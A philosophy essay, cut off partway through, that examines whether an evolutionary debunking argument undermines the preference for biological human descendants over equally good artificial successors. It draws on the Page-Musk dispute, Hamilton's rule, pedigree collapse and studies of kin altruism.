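# Evolutionary debunking of the preference for biological descendants as humanity's successors

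## The preference for biological descendants and how to isolate it

Many people want humanity's successors, the beings that take over our place and influence, to be our biological descendants, linked to someone now alive by a chain of births. They would want this even if other successors, such as artificial minds, were equally happy and wise. Proponents of the evolutionary debunking argument say that natural selection favored ancestors who cared for their own kin, so it would have given us this preference whether or not descent matters morally. They conclude that our having the preference is no evidence that descent matters. Philosophers have made similar arguments against other moral intuitions, including the sense that we owe more to our families than to strangers.

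Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had a well-known quarrel over the question. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), whose sources included two of the guests, reports that it happened at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page finally called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

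Accounts of the quarrel differ. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places it at a birthday celebration in 2013. Musk dated it to 2015 when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also testified that Page thought the extinction of humanity would be fine so long as AI survived. Because Musk was Page's opponent in the argument, his testimony is weak evidence of what Page believes. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* gives a milder version of Page's view, in which digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and things will almost certainly go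 well if we let digital minds be free.

Some people now hold the view, called successionism, that it would be acceptable or good for suitable AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its organizer, Dan Faggella, warned the audience against tying all our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". Even Musk may have moved toward this view. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk treated the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace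 us.

Page and Musk disagreed about whether machines would kill people, whether machine minds would be better than ours, and whether preferring humans is a prejudice. Only the last question concerns the preference for descendants, and that preference itself needs to be separated into its parts.

### Children, lineage and species

Someone who says that our descendants should inherit the future might mean their own children and grandchildren. They might instead care about having distant descendants, such as someone alive in the year 3000. Or they might care about the human species as a whole, regardless of whose descendants its members are.

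A person can have one of these preferences without the others. A woman with no children may care a great deal that humanity survives, while a man who dotes on his grandchildren may not care that his line will end in the twenty-fourth century. Even the preference for one's own children has separable parts, since adoptive parents love their children and share a life with them without the biological link. Biology gives another reason to distinguish these preferences, because under Hamilton's rule, whether natural selection favors helping a relative depends partly on how closely related the two are.

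The preference for the species is itself ambiguous. It could mean wanting *Homo sapiens* to last or wanting our descendants to inherit the future. Our descendants could eventually belong to a different species. Samuel remarks in Vox that *Homo sapiens* has never stopped changing, and that we cannot expect human beings to look the same in a million years. A person grown from synthesized DNA, on the other hand, would belong to the species but have no ancestors. For the next few thousand years, though, the same events would probably satisfy both preferences.

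A weaker wish, that someone will come after us, is easy to mistake for either. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live a full life but know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would make many of your projects pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that nobody will need. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, shares the reaction but denies that our successors have to be human. Artificial beings with similar aims and values could use the cure or look at our paintings. If Danaher is right, dreading an empty world does not by itself show that anyone cares about descent.

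### Wanting something and believing that it matters

At each of these levels, the preference can express different attitudes. Anna, for example, would rather that humanity's successors were human. She may simply want this, as she might want her village's dialect to survive, without thinking that people who feel otherwise are mistaken. She may believe that human descendants matter more, so that anyone, even a Martian, has reason to favor them. Or she may believe that everyone has special reasons to favor their own kind, so that she should favor humans and a Martian should favor Martians.

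Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it applies to everyone alike, and agent-relative if it refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If only the happiness matters, the reason is agent-neutral, and I have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If it matters that she is *my* friend, the reason is agent-relative.

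Agent-relative reasons of this kind are reasons of partiality, which Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, defines as special concern for ourselves and for people with whom we have some special personal relationship. Being partial means giving some individuals' interests more weight because of their relation to oneself. Most people think some partiality is admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) notes that, on the ordinary view, a parent who regarded their own child as merely one among millions would be highly eccentric if not monstrous.

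Partiality is hard to reconcile with universal benevolence, the principle that each individual's good counts equally. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that no individual's good is more important than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He also thought that a rational being must aim at the good of all. Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but questions the second, since each of us has a life of our own to live, and that perspective might itself supply reasons. Anna can respond the same way if her belief is agent-relative. She can agree that human and artificial successors are equally important from an impartial point of view, and still hold that she has more reason to favor the human ones. If she believes that human descendants matter more to everyone, she has to reject Sidgwick's first claim too.

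Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) repeats a news report that Musk, when called a "specieist", answered roughly that yes, he was pro-human, because he liked humanity. On its face, this states what Musk likes. "Specieist", like "racist", is a charge of unjustified bias, and liking humanity does not obviously answer it. Samuel's reply to the successionists, that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us", also gives humans a basis for preferring humanity without giving the Martian any reason to care.

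The distinction matters because debunking arguments target beliefs. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a doting mother who would believe her son's conduct admirable whether he did one thing or the opposite. Once she notices this, she should stop trusting the belief, because his conduct has nothing to do with why she holds it. Kahane calls a process "off track" if it forms beliefs without responding to whether they are true. Debunking removes the mother's justification for her belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false or give her a reason to love her son less.

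An evolutionary debunking argument casts doubt on a belief by attributing it to natural selection, much as we might doubt a mother's praise of her child by attributing it to fondness. The target here is the kin-favoring intuition, the immediate sense that relatives or biological descendants matter more than others do, or give us stronger reasons. Kahane points out that such arguments only work if there is a truth, independent of our attitudes, that the belief could miss. That assumption is close to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (FitzPatrick, 2017) gives the example of wanton cruelty to animals, which on a realist view is wrong because of the animals' suffering and would stay wrong even if everybody approved of it. For someone who thinks our attitudes are the source of moral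 truth, the evolutionary origin of an attitude is no special reason to doubt it.

So a debunking argument does little to undermine Anna's preference if she merely wants human successors, since a desire is neither true nor false. But desires often depend on beliefs. If she wants human successors *because* she thinks they matter more, and then loses confidence in that thought, the desire should weaken too. To check whether her desire depends on that belief, she could ask herself whether she would still want human successors if she became convinced that descent makes no moral difference.

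Someone who believes that human descendants matter more to everyone is directly exposed to debunking, at least if her only support is the intuition. The agent-relative belief, that we have special reasons regarding our own, is exposed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that our intuition of stringent duties to family comes partly from an evolved tendency to favor kin, while separating why people hold a moral belief from whether they are justified in holding it. But the agent-relative belief may have other support. Kahane observes that debunking does most damage when people have no further reasons to give, and a parent can point to years of shared life and to a child's dependence. Nobody has a shared life with a descendant in the year 3000, so the belief is more vulnerable when applied to a distant line, or to the species,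 than to one's children.

### The matched-successors case

To find out whether someone cares about descent itself, we can ask them to compare two futures, five hundred years from now, with everything else held equal. In one, the world's population descends by birth from people alive today. In the other, it consists of artificial minds that humans built and raised. The populations are the same size, and their members are equally conscious, happy and wise. Both grew up with our languages and books, and both still argue about our unsolved problems. Neither history involved killing or coercion, and everyone who wanted human children had them. In the artificial case, more and more people over the generations chose to raise artificial children instead, until the last humans died of old age among friends. Is there any reason to prefer the future with the biological descendants?

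The closest precedent is Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for relationships. Shiller also rules out force and suicide, and imagines humanity petering out over generations in the company of its "artificial progeny". Shiller admits that the assumption about minds is controversial, but Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) defend something like it in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, where they argue that there are possible AIs that differ from human beings in no morally relevant respect. The case requires only that such AIs are possible, not that any existing system is conscious.

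Most of the usual objections to AI successors then no longer apply. Several of the objections below come from Alexander's list of what he hopes Page and his allies are thinking about.

| Objection to AI successors | What the case stipulates |
|---|---|
| They would kill us or seize power | Human numbers fall only through people's own choices about having children |
| Nobody agreed to it | The people living through each history choose it freely and know what it involves |
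| They might not be conscious | Both populations are conscious, and everyone knows it |
| They might amount to a single hive mind | Both consist of separate individuals |
| They might have bad or empty values | Both are equally wise and care about art, science, philosophy and one another |
| Our culture would die with us | Both inherit our languages, history and unfinished work |

The stipulations also remove two reasons to favor the artificial population. Page's idea that the best intelligence would win doesn't support it, because neither population is better. Shiller's main argument doesn't either, because it depends on artificial creatures having significantly better lives than ours.

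The stipulation of consent covers only the people who live through each history. Anna judges from outside and may wish that they had chosen differently, but she cannot explain that wish by saying that someone forced them. So the case does not assume its own answer, though it might seem to, because nobody would choose the artificial history if everyone insisted on human descendants.

Alexander reports that a "residual core of resistance" remains even if the AIs are conscious individuals who care about art and philosophy. To explore it, he imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He is probably right, but the example is a poor test of whether descent matters, because the aliens intend to kill everyone. Alexander himself eventually appeals to the basic rights of life, liberty and property, and says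 he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force. The matched case involves no violation of those rights.

The one remaining difference besides descent is that the artificial population is made of different material, and Anna may be recoiling from silicon. A variant removes this difference by replacing the artificial minds with flesh-and-blood people grown from synthesized DNA, who have no human ancestors but are otherwise just like us. If her reluctance disappears, descent was not what bothered her. The comparison should also leave out uploaded human beings. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes AI that replaces us from posthumans who are transformed versions of us. Someone who wants to survive as an upload hopes to go on living, which is a separate matter from whether they have descendants.

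Another, psychological problem is that people do not always believe a thought experiment's assumptions. Someone can read that the artificial minds are conscious and still doubt it, and the doubt will then look like a preference for descent. The variant with synthesized DNA helps here as well, since hardly anyone doubts that a creature with a human brain can feel.

The case is set centuries ahead, so it tests preferences about one's distant line and about the species, not love for one's actual children. It also shows only whether a preference exists. To learn how strong it is, we can make the artificial population gradually happier and see when Anna changes her mind. If she switches at the first small improvement, descent was only a tie-breaker for her. She gives it great weight if she still chooses the human population when the artificial lives are far better. Shiller's thesis concerns cases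 where the artificial lives are far better, so a person could accept it and still prefer human descendants when everything else is equal.

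## What Hamilton's rule predicts about descendants

Kin selection is natural selection of traits through their effects on relatives who carry copies of the same genes. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the theory in two papers in 1964. Biologists usually state its central result, Hamilton's rule, as the condition rb > c for selection to favor helping a relative. Here r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is how many extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and c is how many fewer the helper has. The rule explains very well why parents would care about their children, but much less well why anyone would care about descendants in the distant future. By itself, it gives no reason to expect people to care about the human species.

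### Deriving the rule

In biologists' models before 1964, a trait could not spread if it left its bearers with fewer offspring. Those models allowed for parental care, since a parent that feeds its existing young may raise more of them to adulthood. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), Hamilton noticed that parental care works for a more general reason. Each child has a one-half chance of carrying any given gene of its parent's, so a gene that causes parents to care for their young tends to benefit copies of itself. A full brother or sister has the same one-half chance. Hamilton wrote that there is "nothing special about the parent-offspring relationship" apart from its closeness and a certain asymmetry.

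Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers help a relative. Each time a carrier helps, it has c fewer offspring and the relative has b more. We want to know whether the variant becomes more common.

On average, a fraction r of the relative's genes are copies of the helper's own, inherited from shared ancestors. The remaining 1 − r are in effect a random draw from the population. So of the benefit b, rb goes to copies of the helper's genes. The other (1 − r)b, which Hamilton called the "diluting effect", goes to genes in the proportions the population already has, so it makes no variant more common relative to its rivals. The helper's own loss of c offspring is entirely a loss to the helper's genes. The net gain to those genes is therefore rb − c, and the variant spreads if rb > c.

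Since r is one half for full siblings, selection favors helping a brother only if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. In Hamilton's model world, where genes strictly determine behavior, everyone would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins, but no one would do so for a single person.

The same arithmetic also allows much harm. Siblings in the model rob each other whenever the thief can use at least half of what it steals. Hamilton adds that, from "a gene's point of view", it is worthwhile to deprive many distant relatives for a small reproductive advantage. The phrase is a figure of speech for counting copies of a gene, but the example shows that the rule doesn't favor general goodwill toward one's extended family.

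### Relatedness and inclusive fitness

Although any two people share the great majority of their DNA, r is only one half for siblings and about zero for strangers, because selection depends on genetic differences. A gene that everybody has cannot become more common, however much people help one another. Helping others makes a variant more common only if the help goes to its carriers more often than it would by chance.

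Leaving aside that we have two copies of most genes, suppose 1% of the population carries a variant. A carrier who helps a random stranger has a 1% chance of helping another carrier. If she helps her brother, there is a one-half chance that he inherited the variant from the same parent, and otherwise he is as likely to have it as anyone else, so his chance is 50.5%. If 90% of the population carries the variant, the stranger's chance is 90% and the brother's is 95%. In both cases the brother's chance is halfway between the stranger's chance and 100%, and that half is r. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, write this as r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the relatedness of the two individuals who interact and Q̄ is the average in the population. For a random member of the population, Q equals Q̄, so r is zero.

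Hamilton also defined inclusive fitness, a quantity that selection tends to increase. To calculate it, we start with the number of offspring an individual has and remove the effects of its neighbors' help and harm. We then add the individual's effects on its neighbors' offspring, each multiplied by r.

Removing the neighbors' help prevents double counting. Wild and West (2026) illustrate this in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* with siblings who carry a gene for helping one another. A carrier loses c offspring by helping, and gains b/2 on average because half of its siblings' help comes from the same gene. Its own help also gives b/2 to copies of the gene in its siblings. If we credit the carrier with both, we get b − c and conclude that helping spreads whenever b exceeds c. But the two b/2 terms count the same offspring, once for the helper and once for the recipient. If we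 count them once, we get b/2 − c, so helping spreads when b/2 exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule for siblings.

### Down a line of descent

A parent passes on half of its genes, so r halves with each generation, from 1/2 for a child to 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/1,024 for a descendant ten generations away. If helping a descendant means having one fewer child, the descendant must have 1/r extra children for the helper to break even genetically. That number rises from 2 for a child to 1,024 after ten generations. Suppose a woman could plant an orchard for a descendant three centuries away, but would have one fewer child if she did. A gene for planting orchards would spread only if the orchard led that descendant to have more than 1,024 extra children.

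These figures assume outbreeding, meaning that mates are unrelated. When relatives have children together, those children can descend from the same person by several routes. Suppose two of a woman's grandchildren, who are first cousins, have a child together. The child has a 1/8 share from her through each parent, or about 1/4 in total, and the break-even benefit falls from 8 to about 4. Hamilton also assumed that selection is slow. A variant that is spreading steadily will appear in an *n*th-generation descendant somewhat more often than 1/2ⁿ of the time.

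Hamilton built the model for relatives of the same generation, since opportunities to help siblings and cousins are much more common than those to help remote descendants. Extending it ten generations ahead also requires assuming that the population stays about the same size. If the population grows, each future birth is a smaller share of the total, so the required benefit is even higher.

The figure of 1/1024 is also an average over descendants who differ greatly. The geneticist Graham Coop explains why in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). We inherit DNA in long chunks, and only about 33 new breaks occur each time a parent passes on a genome. Traced back *k* generations, the DNA you received from your mother is therefore in roughly 22 + 33(*k* − 1) chunks, where 22 is the number of chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes. At ten generations there are 319 chunks but 512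 ancestors on your mother's side, so some of those ancestors contributed none. Coop estimates the chance that a particular ancestor contributed nothing as e to the power −319/512, or about 54%.

Coop (2017), in *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?*, follows one such line. An ancestor six generations back left you only a piece at the tip of chromosome 13 and a section of chromosome 5. Both happened to come from that man's mother, so his father, though certainly your ancestor, gave you none of this DNA. The same calculation works forwards, for someone alive now and a descendant linked to them by a single line:

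| Generations | r | Break-even benefit for a cost of 1 | Chance that the descendant has none of the ancestor's DNA (sex chromosomes aside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (child) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (grandchild) | 1/4 | 4 | about 0 |
| 3 (great-grandchild) | 1/8 | 8 | about 0 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 128 | 3% |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1,024 | 54% |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 32,768 | 97% |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

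Twenty generations is about five hundred years, the same span as in the matched-successors case. Someone alive then who descends from Anna through a single line would be her biological descendant but would typically carry none of her DNA.

Anna may still have a genetic stake in the year 2500, because she may have a great many descendants by then. In a stable population the average person has two children, four grandchildren and, if none of the descendants have children with each other, 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Each of those has an r of 1/1024, so their r values add up to 1, the same as for two children. If Anna could give a benefit to each of those 1,024 people and nobody else, Hamilton's rule would favor it as strongly as giving the same benefit to each of her two children.

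People have never been able to direct help only to their own distant descendants. We don't know who our tenth-generation descendants will be, and they will live among everyone else's. An orchard or a lasting peace would benefit the descendants of Anna's rivals too. Hamilton, writing about relatives in general, doubted that selection would produce fine discriminations among distant ones. He calculated that the advantage of helping only full siblings, rather than full and half-siblings alike, is more than four times the advantage of making the corresponding distinction among cousins.

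Help that doesn't reduce the helper's own reproduction may be an exception. If c is zero, any positive r is enough, so Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, expects animals that have finished reproducing to behave entirely altruistically. Some moths that rely on camouflage seem to wear themselves out after laying their eggs, which helps their neighbors because a bird that finds one moth gets better at finding others. An old woman's gift to remote descendants may also leave her own reproduction unaffected. But she could usually give the same thing to a nearer relative. A great-grandchild would have to benefit four times as much as a child for the gift to spread her genes equally well, and Hamilton thought that selection on behavior after reproduction is generally weak.

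### How lines of descent merge

The lines of descent I have so far treated as separate soon overlap. Your family tree has about a million places twenty generations back and about a trillion at forty, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so the same people must fill many places. Coop (2017), in *Our vast shared family tree*, calls this pedigree collapse.

The statistician Joseph Chang calculated how far back we have to go to find a common ancestor of everyone alive. If people mate at random, the answer is about log₂N generations for a population of size N, or 20 generations for a million people. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the anthropologist John Hawks applies this to the future. If the population stays at eight billion for the next 33 generations, roughly a thousand years, at least one person alive now will be an ancestor of the entire species.

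Real people do not mate at random, and oceans have long separated some populations. Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang therefore simulated growth, migration and marriage more realistically in a 2004 paper in *Nature*. In their simulation, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived around 55 CE, according to Freethought Blogs' *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006). Every person living in about 2000 BCE was an ancestor either of everybody alive today or of nobody alive today. Very conservative assumptions moved the two dates back to 1415 BCE and 5353 BCE. The dates are still this recent because occasional links between groups are enough to connect their ancestry. Olson, in *Research on Ancestry*, compares human mating to a network of loosely connected clusters that can behave much like a single tight cluster. Coop (2019) similarly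 estimates that nearly everyone who lived about 6,000 years ago and has descendants today is an ancestor of us all.

The common ancestor from whom people inherited a given gene lived much further back than their most recent common ancestor in the family tree. Scientific American explains that each gene passes through only one line of the tree, so the time back to a shared genetic ancestor rises in proportion to population size rather than to its logarithm.

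If people go on mixing as they have, then several thousand years from now Anna will be an ancestor of everyone or of no one. This weakens the idea of favoring one's own distant line. If her line and her neighbor Boris's both survive, their descendants will be the same people, so anything she does for hers she also does for his. Her r with any of them, measured against the population average, is about zero, because they are all her descendants and none is more closely related to her than the rest. Wanting to have descendants in the year 8000 therefore amounts to wanting the human population to survive and one's line not to die out early.

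### The species and the far future

Hamilton's rule describes competition between gene variants within a population, so it matters who gets the benefit and not only how large it is. Imagine a population of 1,000 in which people would normally have two children each and, for simplicity, each child copies one parent's variant. A hundred people have a variant that makes them work for the good of everyone. The work leaves each of them with 0.1 fewer children but gives everyone in the population, carriers included, 0.5 more. The carriers now have 2.4 children each and everyone else has 2.5. The population has grown faster than it would have without the carriers, but their variant's share of it has fallen from 10% to 9.6% and will keep falling each generation.

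Hamilton therefore dismissed accounts based on "benefit to the species" as "pseudo-explanations". Selection between groups could in principle favor such a variant, if groups without it kept dying out. But The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* notes that the individual's interests almost always win when they conflict with the group's.

Human extinction would destroy a variant along with all of its rivals, so a variant that made people work to prevent extinction would save those rivals too, while putting its own carriers at a reproductive disadvantage. Humanity has also never gone extinct, so our ancestors cannot have been selected by surviving extinction while other humans died out.

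In the matched-successors case, the future with human descendants preserves everyone's lines and the artificial one ends them all, so preferring the first gives Anna's genes no advantage over Boris's. Natural selection would have ample variation to act on during the artificial history, while some people were raising biological children and others were raising artificial ones. Any inherited tendency to choose biological children would become more common among the remaining humans, but that preference concerns one's own children, not the species.

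Taken alone, then, Hamilton's rule predicts concern for close relatives, and no concern for the species or for the far future as such. If people do feel that concern, it needs some further explanation. (Hamilton's descendants are biological ones. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word more widely, to include AIs.)

### What selection favors and what people want

Hamilton's rule does not imply that anyone wants to spread their genes. According to Hamilton, an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness" in proportion to relatedness. The word "seem" matters because a bird can behave as though it were calculating relatedness without knowing that genes exist.

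Hamilton describes experiments in which the biologist Niko Tinbergen put strange chicks among those of herring gulls. The gulls accepted the strange chicks for two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week. Chicks start to wander at about this age, so a gull that could not tell them apart would begin to waste food on its neighbors' young. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognize their own chicks, while ground-nesting sooty terns learn in about four days. Selection explains this difference, but the gull itself responds to whether a chick is familiar.

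A trait's function, as biologists sometimes use the word, is the advantage that made it spread. The motive is what the animal or person wants, if anything, and it can differ from the function. Emperor penguins that have lost a chick are reportedly eager to foster other penguins' young, which Hamilton lists among the facts that fit his theory badly. A father who sits up all night with a sick daughter does so because he wants her to get better, even though he might spread more copies of his genes by donating sperm.

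Selection may have favored a motive because of its effects on children and siblings, but the motive can extend to anyone who triggers it. It does not follow that Anna's love for her children is really a desire to reproduce her DNA, that she must care less about a great-grandchild once she learns that r is 1/8, or that she cannot care about people in the year 3000 because her r with them is nearly zero. We cannot work out from Hamilton's rule how far the motive extends in humans. That requires experiments on whom people actually help.

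For the debunking argument, this means that even if kin selection explains parental love, it does not automatically explain a preference about the species. That preference would have to be a by-product of parental love or have a different origin.

### Whether the rule is true

Biologists have argued about Hamilton's rule for decades, and the argument became heated in 2010, when Nowak and colleagues claimed that the rule "almost never holds". One of them, E. O. Wilson, had been among the main proponents of the theory behind the rule. They were writing about eusocial species, such as ants and termites, in which some members of a colony give up reproduction to raise the offspring of others. They objected that the theory works only if effects on reproduction add up and arise between pairs of individuals, whereas many tasks in a colony need several workers at once. They also argued that eusociality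 began because a nest that could be defended was an advantage, and that close relatedness was a consequence of eusociality, not its cause.

Many biologists disagreed. One reply, published in 2011, maintained that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. That reply had 137 signatories, according to Woodford's *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (2019).

Both sides had a point, because they were defining b and c differently. We can define the cost of an act as the number of offspring the helper loses by helping. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) shows that the rule can then fail. Alternatively, we can fit a straight line to data on who helped and who had how many offspring, and define b and c as its slopes. With these definitions rb > c always gives the right answer, but *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) points out that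 this is only because the answer is already built into the slopes. We have to know whether the trait spread before we can calculate them.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes keeping Hamilton's rule where effects add up and using longer rules elsewhere. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, but only if both partners cooperate. Van Veelen's rule for this case multiplies the benefit by r + (1 − r)p, the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, where p is the share of cooperators in the population. For siblings this chance is at least one half, so cooperation always spreads. For strangers it is p, so cooperation spreads once more than a third of the population cooperates. Hamilton's simple rule predicts no costly cooperation between strangers.

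This matters for explaining kindness to people outside the family. But it does little to explain concern for people in the far future, because a benefit that requires both sides to cooperate cannot arise between Anna and someone born eight hundred years after her death.

In November 2026, Wild and West defended inclusive fitness against Fromhage and colleagues, who want to replace it with a measure that also counts the offspring an individual has because its neighbors helped. Wild and West reply that this measure brings back double counting and gives correct answers only when a second error cancels the first.

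The debunking argument needs selection to favor care for kin, and these critics don't deny that it does. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) report in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that even Nowak's side did not mean that relatedness is unimportant. A reviewer of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* remarks that everyone generally agrees relatedness can be "a game changer". The evolutionary explanation of parental care is even more secure, because the older models that Hamilton set out to extend could already provide it. If Nowak and colleagues are right that ordinary natural selection is explanation enough, that explanation still depends on numbers of offspring and does not require that relatives really matter more.

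The dispute gives us reason to treat the worked numbers as approximate. Birch (2017) argues in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are probably never exactly true of real populations, though they are approximately true when selection is weak. The break-even benefit for a tenth-generation descendant may not be 1,024, but the debunking argument does not depend on the exact figure.

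## Whether kin selection explains human preferences for relatives and for the species

The debunking argument depends on the causal claim that kin selection gave us the kin-favoring intuition. Hamilton's rule alone cannot establish this, so we need evidence of how people behave. Psychologists have asked people whom they would rescue, tested whether they would endure pain to earn money for relatives, and studied how they come to treat someone as a brother or sister. The results support the claim fairly well for our preference for close relatives. Kin selection is only one of several candidate explanations for our preference for the human species, and it is not the best supported.

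### Whom people help

Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in imaginary situations. The participants were students in the United States and Japan, according to a Lumen Learning textbook. When a life was at stake, as in a building fire, the students favored closer relatives over more distant ones, and a woman who could still have children over one past menopause. For everyday favors, they gave kinship less weight and preferred to help the very young, the very old, the sick and the poor.

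If selection shaped these choices, kinship should matter more in deciding whom to rescue from a fire than in deciding whom to help with an errand, because a rescue affects how many children the person helped goes on to have and an errand hardly does. A rule of putting family first would apply to errands too. But the students risked nothing by answering, and they may have said what they thought a good brother or daughter would say.

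In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to squat with their backs against a wall, as though sitting on a chair, for as long as they could. The thighs carry the body's weight in this position, and the pain increases sharply after about 100 seconds. Volunteers knew beforehand who would receive money from each attempt, and the longer they held the position, the more that person received. Each volunteer repeated the exercise for themselves, for a parent or sibling (r = 1/2), for a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (r = 1/4), and for a cousin (r = 1/8). None of the relatives lived with the volunteer, and volunteers learned the purpose of the experiment only after it was over.

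The first 24 volunteers, students at Oxford, earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held out. They lasted longest for themselves, less long for a parent or sibling, and less again for the group that included aunts and nephews. They held out at least as long for cousins as for that group, even though cousins are more distant relatives. The men held out longer for cousins, while the women made no reliable distinction among relatives.

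In a second experiment, 40 London students earned 70 pence for the recipient with every 20 seconds they held out, and two unrelated recipients were added, a best friend of the same sex and a children's charity. Endurance again tended to fall along the researchers' ordering, from the students themselves down to the charity. This time, though, the students did not hold out reliably longer for themselves than for a parent or sibling, although by Hamilton's rule their own gain should have counted twice as much. This may be partly because the pain climbs so steeply that someone who valued a payment twice as much might last only a few seconds longer. The times can therefore show the order in which people favor their relatives, but not how much more they favor one than another.

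The researchers ran a third experiment in Zulu villages in South Africa. The three experiments involved 150 people in total, according to BBC News' *Pain all relative, scientists say* (2007). Participants in both cultures favored closer relatives, though not in strict proportion to r. Zulu has different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, while English does not, so the similarity between the two groups makes it less likely that the English results merely reflect English ideas about family. Madsen and colleagues also ruled out differences of generation, sexual attraction and the exchange of favors as explanations.

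Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, measured the most that people would pay for someone else to receive $50. If dollars stood in for offspring, Hamilton's rule would put the limit at $25 for a full sibling, $12.50 for a half-sibling and $6.25 for a first cousin. Levy and Lo report good agreement with these predictions. The fit is closer than the theory would lead us to expect, because $50 does far more for a poor sister than for a rich one, and no one's ancestors faced choices about dollars. The result is good evidence that people value relatives roughly in order of relatedness (r), but weaker evidence that their minds contain anything like Hamilton's rule.

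Parents show the bias clearly. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites research in which adults said they would be more willing to go to jail or give up a kidney for their own child than for a niece, nephew or friend's child.

Factors other than kin selection could also explain all this. Relatives tend to live near one another and return each other's favors, and their neighbors expect them to. As *Family ties* points out, a bias toward kin is not necessarily evidence of kin selection. Social pressure can also strengthen the bias. Suppose two brothers have a poor cousin. Each brother's genes benefit if the other helps her, so each has a reason to reward the other's generosity. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* models groups in which people do this and finds that they can evolve to be very generous to relatives even when r is small.

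Still, selection probably has something to do with the human preference for relatives. Relatedness affects behavior in birds, rodents and monkeys, which have no inheritance customs or moral pressure to favor family. Anyone who thinks the human preference is purely cultural would have to explain why humans lost a tendency so common among other animals and then learned it again from each other.

### Relatedness or emotional closeness

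A simpler explanation is that people help those they feel close to, and usually feel closest to close relatives. Korchmaros and Kenny (2001), in *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness*, tested this by asking college students which family members they would be most likely to give life-saving help to. How close the students felt to each relative explained some, but not all, of the effect of relatedness on whom they would help.

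Closeness may be the motive through which kin selection led people to help their relatives. It would be a competing explanation only if it came from something else, such as a general tendency to like whoever we spend time with.

One way to find out is to compare full siblings with half-siblings, who may grow up in the same home but differ in r. *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* (2020) did this in two studies. The first found no effect of relatedness on closeness after controlling for age differences, and in both studies full siblings had more conflict than half-siblings. The paper suggests that this is because full siblings compete for the same parents' attention. That is compatible with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that siblings will sometimes benefit themselves at each other's expense. But if both closeness and conflict count as evidence for kin selection,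 studies like this one can't test it well.

*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) examined households that combine children from different relationships and found that living together influenced how siblings got on more than genetic relatedness did. This is consistent with kin selection, because people can't see genes, so selection could only have acted through cues they can detect, such as living together.

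### How people recognize siblings

Herring gulls treat the chicks they are used to as their own. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed that people also identify their siblings by cues like this, and described two. An older child sees their mother caring for a newborn, who in the past was almost certainly a brother or sister. A younger child cannot have seen this, so they rely on how many years the two live together while growing up.

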